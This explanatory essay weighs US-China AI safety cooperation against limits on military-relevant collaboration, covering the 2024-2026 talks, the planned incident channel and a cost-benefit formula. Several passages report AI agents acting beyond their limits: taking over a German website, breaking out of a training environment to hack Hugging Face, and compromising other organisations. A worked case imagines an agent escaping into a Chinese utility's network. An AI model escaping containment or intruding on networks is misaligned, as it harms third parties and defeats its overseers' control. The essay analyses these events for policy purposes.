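# Should the United States sustain AI safety cooperation with China while restricting military-relevant AI collaboration?

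## What is being proposed, and what terms does the debate use?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats the technology as a foundation of its economic and military power. People in both governments also worry that AI could harm either country, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon or by escaping its operators' control. The two governments first held talks on such dangers in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to hold more. Americans disagree about how far these contacts should go, since work that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it stronger.

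One proposal takes a middle course. The United States would keep cooperating with China on AI safety where little sensitive knowledge is at stake, and would restrict joint work that could strengthen China's military. That combines three claims:

- The United States should continue AI safety cooperation with China, meaning any joint or parallel effort to reduce serious harm from AI.
- It should confine this cooperation to non-sensitive areas, the kinds of safety work that neither reveal security secrets nor noticeably strengthen a rival's AI.
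- It should restrict military-relevant AI collaboration, meaning joint work, or transfers of technology or knowledge, that could improve China's weapons, intelligence or cyber operations.

Trade policy already uses the term "non-sensitive". After President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced a joint Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, quotes from the official fact sheet. Knowledge is harder to sort than goods, which officials can list, because much AI research is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes or makes AI both safer and more capable. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggests that the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups who try to make a model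 misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. It says they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge that they feed into the models.

A person can accept any one of the three claims and reject the others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi, beginning with nuclear weapons. Someone who agrees supports cooperation but rejects limiting it to non-sensitive areas. That person can still want to restrict military-relevant collaboration, because two governments can discuss weapons, or make matching promises about them, without helping each other build them.

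Supporters of talks also split over export controls, the rules that limit the sale or transfer of goods, software or knowledge abroad. The best-known ones in this debate bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced American AI chips. According to the news site Domino Theory, when news of a possible dialogue broke in May 2026, some specialists argued that it would require the United States to loosen these controls, and others that it would require keeping or tightening them. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes an essay in which Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called for keeping the chip restrictions and also wrote that slowing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". A hawk who would prefer no cooperation can accept limiting it to non-sensitive areas as a fallback if contacts take place anyway.

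How much the proposal would forbid depends on how broadly one reads "military-relevant". A narrow reading covers, for example, joint research on targeting software or with a weapons institute. McGuire, who led US policy on Chinese AI at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, reads the term about as broadly as possible in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire regards modern AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons yet created and concludes that neither country should help the other develop advanced models at all.

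### Why these two countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Singer's examples in May 2026 were two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the US and Chinese governments to try to agree on a definition of the term at their first meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

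American companies lead at the frontier and Chinese companies follow some months behind, which leaves other countries with much less influence over how developers test and release the strongest models. In a written interview published before the May summit, Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, argued that the two countries both develop the most advanced systems and are potential targets of criminals or terrorists who misuse them (Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). If only one country's developers built in strong safeguards, an attacker could choose the least restrictive model from the other, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

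The problem is greater with open-weight models, which many writers call "open-source". Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), then run and modify the model. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. American companies keep most of their frontier models closed, which means customers can use them only through the company's own service, and the company can refuse a dangerous request or cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that users can change the model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it difficult to keep the original safeguards in place.

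Harm can also cross borders without any malicious user. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, often over the internet, can go wrong and affect networks in other countries. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German website in the spring of 2026 and posted on it roughly 18,000 times. No Chinese model or engineer was involved, but American agents could take over a Chinese site in the same way, and Chinese agents could take over an American one. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents to hack its water authorities any more than Americans want theirs hacked.

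A Chinese expert whose views appeared in the newsletter aisafetychina warns of a further danger, particular to rivals, that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The same expert thinks a sweeping US-China framework is unrealistic and prefers cooperation in narrow areas "where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared", so limiting the scope of cooperation has some support on the Chinese side too.

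### What the two sides would talk about, and how

Much of the practical discussion concerns evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. One evaluation might measure whether a model can help discover new pathogens, and another whether it tries to evade its operator's control. Singer compares evaluations to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, except that developers keep updating a model after its release and users find abilities in it that nobody had noticed. Neither country has settled standards for such tests.

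Much of the mistrust concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger AI model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker, cheaper model on the answers to copy the stronger model's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but the dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model without permission. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, in a memo quoted in Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit*. Chinese officials reply that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and monopolise the industry.

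Export controls can apply to models as well as chips. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, and that the company took Fable off the market. The order covered foreigners in general, including allies. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

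Official dialogue, or Track I, means talks between governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the current talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced them as a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the American name does not limit the talks to hypothetical machines that outthink humans. The two governments also agreed on an incident channel, a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

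Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together scientists, scholars or former officials who do not represent their governments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes one example, a six-day visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 during which a group from the American think tank asked Chinese counterparts how they approach AI risk. Unofficial dialogue is not always clearly separate from official talks. Fox News reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a Capitol Hill panel that same month with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who both have ties to a committee that advises China's science ministry on AI governance. Nobody on the panel could commit either government to anything, but some of them could pass messages to officials at home.

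These contacts take place during a partial decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment, research and technology ties between the two countries. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China, and Beijing blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore.

### Coordination and collaboration

People who argue about "cooperation" often mean different things by it, from a shared sentence in a communiqué to a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "cooperation" as the umbrella term for coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue a common goal and then act independently, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. Bucknall and colleagues note that scholars have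 no standard usage, so other writers may use these terms differently.

Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed their intention to guide AI towards beneficial uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint test of a model by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI.

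The difference matters to the proposal mainly because collaboration reveals more than coordination does. A government can sign a statement like the one from Seoul without showing anyone its models, tests or code. In a joint test, staff on each side learn about the other's methods and perhaps about the model. The joint exercise with Britain was between close allies. As worded, the restriction on military-relevant work therefore applies to collaboration and transfers. It still allows coordination on military subjects, such as the matching 2024 statements by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

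### The main American positions

Americans who write about the question take four main positions. Some want binding agreements that would restrict AI developers or slow development. Others want a modest, regular exchange of information about risks and safety methods, with no bargaining. McGuire wants narrow talks about safety alone, along with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls to widen the American lead in AI and so give Washington more leverage. Others want no talks because they regard China as an adversary that would exploit any dialogue.

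Supporters of binding agreements differ in ambition. In September 2026 seventeen senators asked Trump to discuss guardrails and global standards with Xi, including technical means of verifying compliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, calls the goal a "formal agreement". The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The Center for American Progress,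 in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), falls between this camp and the next because it recommends talks on slowing development but doesn't expect them to produce a treaty soon.

Among those who favour exchange, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, uses the phrase "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country acts on safety because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and learns from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the same idea and rule out even shared norms as a goal. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advises talking without signing anything in the subtitle of its *AI Dialogue with China*.

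Like Sheehan, McGuire would keep export controls off the agenda of the talks. But he wants an agreement that constrains both countries, as the senators do. He thinks China will take such an agreement seriously only after the United States has widened its lead.

Outright opposition to talks is harder to attribute to a named person. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussions about AI's risks, but he was referring to Sanders's panel, not to talks between governments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, came close to opposing official talks when he told Semafor that he did not "see the path right now", that intellectual property theft was likely and that he would be "very wary". In the same article, Andy Kim, a Democrat from New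 Jersey, was open to a dialogue if he could see the details, and James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported one.

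## What have official US-China talks on AI produced since 2024?

The United States and China have published no signed agreement on AI. Besides the 2024 statements on nuclear weapons, they issued matching announcements in September 2026 of a recurring dialogue and an incident channel. The rest of the record is largely one side's claims about what the other accepted. All of this is coordination, and neither government has disclosed a joint test or any other technical collaboration with the other. The official record therefore cannot yet show whether such work would leak sensitive knowledge.

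### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy, led the American side. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a translation of the ministry's summary by the website Geopolitechs. China also sent officials from its science, planning and industry ministries, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

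Before the first talks, an American official quoted in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) expected the two sides to exchange views on technical risks and explain how they define "risk" and "safety", but not to issue a joint statement.

Each government then published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) described a "candid and constructive" discussion of how each country manages AI risk, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese summary, which the state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and recorded a protest against American "restrictions and repression" of China's AI industry.

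Later accounts differ on what the meeting was about. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, discussed it alongside forums on military AI, such as the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* described it as an attempt to avert "hypothetical AI catastrophes". The official summaries support neither emphasis. Both governments wrote about risks in general and about governance, and neither mentioned weapons, armed forces or human extinction. China's advance notice, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), likewise listed "technological risks", global governance and other issues. Officials may still have raised military subjects in private.

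No second round followed. MacCarthy and Schonander link this to who attended and recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. In *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Geopolitechs adds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's America specialists led China's delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

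That mismatch probably mattered, but the delegations had also agreed only to exchange views, so neither side had any further obligations once they had done so. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with the nuclear statements that Biden and Xi made six months later. The timing is consistent with that claim, but neither government's summary of the meeting mentions nuclear weapons.

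The two governments then held no formal talks on AI for two years. The gap began under Biden, who left office eight months after the Geneva talks without a second meeting. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Once Trump returned, according to Geopolitechs, their dealings on AI centred on chip controls and access to computing power.

### Beijing, May 2026

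Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026 reopened the subject. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had by then published a fact sheet on the visit but had not yet formally announced any AI dialogue.

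American officials confirmed the plan in different terms in interviews. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump answered "That could be", then said guardrails were hard to propose between competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

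Bessent expected talks within "four to eight weeks", but Beijing had not confirmed that timetable. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China's Foreign Ministry had made no further public comment since the summit. The same month, the Washington Examiner cited a Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. The first meeting took place about eighteen weeks after Trump left Beijing.

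### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters on September 20. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

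The Chinese account was much less detailed. Xinhua's report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described consultations on trade and ended with a single sentence saying that the teams had also discussed AI. It did not mention an alert system. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Chinese state media had also used the word "first" for the Geneva talks.

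In practice the 2026 dialogue was a new start with different people. Diplomats and national security officials had run the Geneva meeting. Xinhua named Bessent, He and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as participants in the New York meeting, which was mainly about trade. That gave the talks the seniority that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Neither government has said whether technical experts attended.

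The meeting also took place at a tense time. On September 8, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless". George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that he considered the meeting a success simply because the two sides had agreed to keep talking. He expected substantive progress only once they trusted each other more.

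Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. That morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late on September 25 the White House listed the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both documents.

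| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
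| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two versions agree closely, which makes this the firmest result of the talks so far. It is still modest, because both governments promised to exchange views and create a channel but did not promise to test models, report particular events or limit anything.

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed on the American name for the technology, but the State Council's wording does not support that claim. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

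### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. China's public summary of the plans listed neither model testing nor human judgment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of November 17, the two governments had announced no separate date for the exchange.

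Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting was friendly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. In public, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

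No public report of a separate session had surfaced by early December, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Officials may have met without saying so, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If they do, the exchange was a political discussion. There is no public evidence that specialists compared testing methods, as Bessent had expected them to.

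China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. On AI, by contrast, neither government has published a date or a list of participants. Chen told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to begin with something easy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

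### What the incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises. Sun thinks it would need designated contact points, a way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergency communication. These would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions before either miscalculates. Officials have not made any such arrangements public.

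Neither government has said who would staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it for the United States but does not normally investigate break-ins to computer networks. Trade officials who received an alert would have to consult cyber specialists before answering it. Both countries would also need people on duty at night, since Washington and Beijing are twelve or thirteen hours apart.

American officials have also described the incidents to be reported in three different ways. On September 20 Bessent referred to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later the White House referred only to "SI incidents", which Stan points out it did not define. In November Bessent referred to serious incidents, and EconoTimes describes the idea as one government notifying the other about its own models.

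Under the September 20 wording, officials could decline to report a break-in at a small company because it didn't threaten either country's national security. Under the November wording, a government would report what its own country's models had done, but it is unclear whether it could also use the channel to ask about an attack that seemed to come from the other country's models.

The two countries will have to negotiate a definition. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual reporting of safety incidents, but writes that China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

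A definition also needs a threshold, and Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained how serious an incident must be to require notice or what kind of notice each side would give. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many reports that they stop reading them, while one set too high may delay the first message until the other government has begun to retaliate. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

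Neither government has said what the recipient of an alert must do. A requirement to acknowledge the message within an hour, for example, would commit the recipient to very little, and the sender would know that somebody had read it. Without such a requirement, the sender cannot tell whether silence means the other side is investigating, has missed the message or is preparing a response.

The channel also depends on companies, which usually see an incident before any government does. Lim and Kok call private-sector involvement a missing element of the plan, and events in July 2026 support their view. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic discovered only later that its own models had compromised three other organisations that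 month, and a government can't pass on a warning about an incident the developer hasn't noticed. In September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting.

### A worked case: an agent breaks into a foreign network

A new agent that an American company is testing for hacking ability could escape the test environment and enter the network of a Chinese water utility. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a swarm of about 700 agents, happened in much the same way, except that the victim was not in China.

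The utility's engineers see an intrusion from American servers. They can't easily tell whether it is a criminal, an American intelligence operation or a runaway program, and their government has to consider the worst of these. Meanwhile, the company may not know that anything is wrong. When it finds out, it has to work out whose network the agent entered and tell someone in Washington, who must decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Each step can take hours or days, while the agent may still be active.

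A useful first message could be short. It would say that the agent belongs to an American company, that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the company has shut the agent down. It would also list the internet addresses used by the agent, so the utility could find every machine the agent had reached. None of this reveals how the model works or how the company trained it, so an incident channel fits a policy limited to non-sensitive areas.

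The main difficulty is getting Chinese officials to believe the message, since an intelligence service that had been caught inside the utility might send the same one. The Americans could offer the agent's full activity logs as proof, but those might reveal its hacking methods and the weaknesses it exploited. More convincing evidence is likely to be more sensitive. A record of accurate earlier alerts would help, because it would give Chinese officials some reason to trust a short message without the logs.

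A Chinese open-weight model would raise a different problem. Someone in a third country could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it as an agent to attack an American utility. Moonshot would have no logs, because the model was running on somebody else's computers, and Beijing might know less about the attack than the victim did. A rule that each government reports on its own country's models would require China to report an attack it could not see. The channel would work better if the victim's government could also open a case by asking the other government what it knew.

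### Earlier hotlines

Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a patchy record. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. As in the case of the runaway agent, Washington had an innocent explanation for something that looked deliberate, but could not deliver it when it was most needed.

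In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China refused. Better communications equipment would not have helped, because American officials knew whom to call and China knew they were calling.

An AI channel might do better than these precedents suggest. Bessent and He have dealt with each other regularly, and a call about a faulty program may be easier to accept than one about a bombing or a shot-down aircraft. Sun argues that the channel does not require strategic trust to start, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. That is a fair answer to Chen's view that substance must wait for trust, at least for setting up the channel. Using it is harder, because an emergency line matters only in a crisis,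 and contacts failed during the crises of both 1999 and 2023. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could easily set up such a mechanism, but that it is unclear whether they will use it effectively.

Several proposals are meant to make answering routine. Kelly and colleagues argue in their article's title that "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, proposes that the two countries rehearse AI emergencies, either together or in parallel, and hold a separate dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks. Rehearsals would show whether an alert reaches the right officials. They would also put duty officers in regular contact, so that picking up the phone in a crisis would be routine and less of a political gesture. A shared vocabulary would make it less likely that one side reports an "incident" and the other understands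 it as an "attack". The two sides could start with break-ins that companies have already disclosed, such as the one at Hugging Face, because discussing published facts would reveal nothing new.

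## Why would the United States help a rival make its AI safer?

An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong. Helping China prevent accidents is a bigger step, because it gives a rival something of value. American supporters have four reasons for doing so, none of which depends on goodwill towards Beijing. First, a Chinese AI system that fails, or that criminals misuse, can hurt Americans. Second, each country is likely to race harder if it believes the other is reckless. Third, China has regulated AI for several years, and Americans could learn from its experience. Fourth, officials who have never dealt with each other will struggle to cooperate in an emergency.

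### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on most of these reasons when he proposed "AI safety in parallel" in July 2026. Sheehan doubts that the two countries can currently reach strong binding agreements. He expects each country to make the most important decisions on its own, with leaders acting on national and political self-interest. Under his proposal, talks would help each side get better at building AI safely and show it what the other is doing about safety.

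The two sides would exchange warnings about new threats and methods for finding and reducing dangerous abilities in AI models. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable subjects would be how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. The official dialogue would cover the more sensitive matters, and unofficial dialogue would cover the rest. Explaining how to test for an ability can come close to explaining how to build it, so the two sides would discuss only their general approach to testing if the details seemed too risky to share.

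The plan doesn't require Americans to trust Chinese officials. If the officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how China tests for it and what happens when a model fails the test. Usually only people who have worked on the problem can answer such questions at length. Sheehan wants to build confidence that the other side understands the danger, whatever its intentions. He concedes that officials who understand a risk may still do nothing about it, so Americans would have to weigh what they hear against China's interests. The method also depends on including specialists in the talks.

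Sheehan also rules out a bargain in which China does more on safety and the United States loosens its export controls on chips. Making AI safe is a long, changing task, and he argues that a government would do it half-heartedly as a concession. If a bargain is all that Chinese officials want, he says, the Americans should walk away. Under this rule, the United States can't use the talks to get China to do anything it doesn't already want to do. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach might not be enough.

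### Harm that crosses borders

The argument from cross-border harm depends on two premises. The first is that China will have powerful AI whatever the United States does. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls have delayed this outcome but won't prevent it, because China has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more computing power. The second premise is that Chinese AI could hurt Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) lists several ways this could happen, including the spread of dangerous biotechnology, a crisis that begins when an autonomous military system fails, and a large accident involving AI embedded in the world economy.

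*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the possibility that people lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. Americans would then suffer no matter which country had built it. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is, and they recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others.

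The case for helping is weakest in its assumption that American help would make much difference. An accident in a Chinese laboratory would probably hurt Chinese people first, so China has its own reasons to prevent one. RAND notes that Chinese researchers are also likely to discover most of the same techniques eventually. That reduces both the benefit and the risk of sharing, since China would gain only the months before it found the technique itself. RAND warns that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A few months could matter for safety too, because a missing safeguard is more dangerous when models are improving quickly.

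### The precedent of nuclear locks

The main precedent for helping a rival with safety is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. A rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb was a danger to Americans, so a better Soviet lock made the United States safer. The early locks were simple enough that the United States could explain them without revealing sensitive information about its weapons.

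The United States did not do the same for China or Pakistan. In his 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology and the relationships between scientists. Americans could give the Soviets the basic idea and leave them to build their own version. Later locks were more complex, and useful help would have required specialists from both countries to work closely together, at the risk of exposing details of their weapons. Such work requires trust built over years, which American scientists lacked with their Chinese and Pakistani counterparts. RAND also concludes that the lack of earlier contact hindered sharing, even though circumstances tended to favour it. In Pakistan's case, American policymakers also feared that better locks would encourage its military to keep nuclear weapons closer to launch.

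The comparison with AI holds only in part. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but some techniques that make an AI model safer also make it more capable. Nobody has a finished safeguard for AI to share, either, and Sheehan points out that even the leading scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. Control also differs. Governments control nuclear weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI models, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight ones.

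The precedent therefore supports sharing simple ideas, such as which dangers to test for or what an incident report should contain. It gives much less support to close technical collaboration, which did not happen with China even on nuclear locks. RAND similarly suggests that, for AI, it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting.

### Is a safer rival worth a more capable one?

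Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Whether that is right depends on how the United States values the two effects. Under some simplifying assumptions, sharing pays if

pL[1 − (1 − s)(1 + d)] > cV

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the chance that the rival's AI causes serious harm in the United States if Americans don't share the technique.
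- L is what that harm would cost the United States.
- s is the safety gain, meaning the share of the risk that the technique removes each time someone uses the AI.
- d is the extra deployment that the safety gain encourages.
- c is the rival's capability gain in percentage points.
- V is what each of those points costs the United States.

Before any sharing, the expected harm is p times L. The technique multiplies that harm by (1 − s), and extra deployment multiplies it by (1 + d). The left side of the formula is the expected harm that sharing prevents, and the right side is the disadvantage of facing a more capable rival.

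As an illustration, suppose a rival's AI has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, for an expected harm of $10 billion. If deployment stays the same, a technique that cuts this risk by 25 percent prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. Suppose the technique also gives the rival two points of capability. Sharing it then makes sense if each point costs the United States less than $1.25 billion.

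Nobody has a reliable figure for V, and much of the disagreement between supporters and critics comes from different estimates of it. Someone who shares McGuire's view that frontier models are powerful hacking weapons will set V very high. The chance of harm matters just as much, because if it were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the break-even cost would rise tenfold, to $12.5 billion per point.

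The result also depends on how people respond to the safety gain. RAND warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A more reliable model is a more attractive one for a power grid or an army. American policymakers had the same worry about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. With the other values unchanged, extra deployment has these effects:

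| Extra deployment (d) | Expected harm to the United States | Break-even cost per capability point (V) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls by $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 10 percent | Falls by $1.75 billion | $875 million |
| One third | Does not change | Zero |
| 50 percent | Rises by $1.25 billion | None, because sharing always loses |

If each use of the AI becomes a quarter less risky but the rival uses it a third more, the total risk stays the same. The United States then gains no safety and still faces a more capable rival.

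Larger safety gains are much harder to cancel through wider deployment. If a technique halves the risk, deployment must double before the benefit disappears, and if it removes 90 percent of the risk, deployment must grow tenfold. This is a reason to share a few very effective safeguards rather than many small improvements.

The formula treats every use as equally dangerous. If the extra deployment were mainly in weapons or nuclear command systems, a much smaller increase could cancel the benefit. If the United States shared only techniques that add nothing to capability, it would remove the harm on the right side of the formula but would not prevent extra deployment. RAND notes that even non-technical cooperation, such as work on risk management, could encourage riskier use.

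### What models of technology races predict

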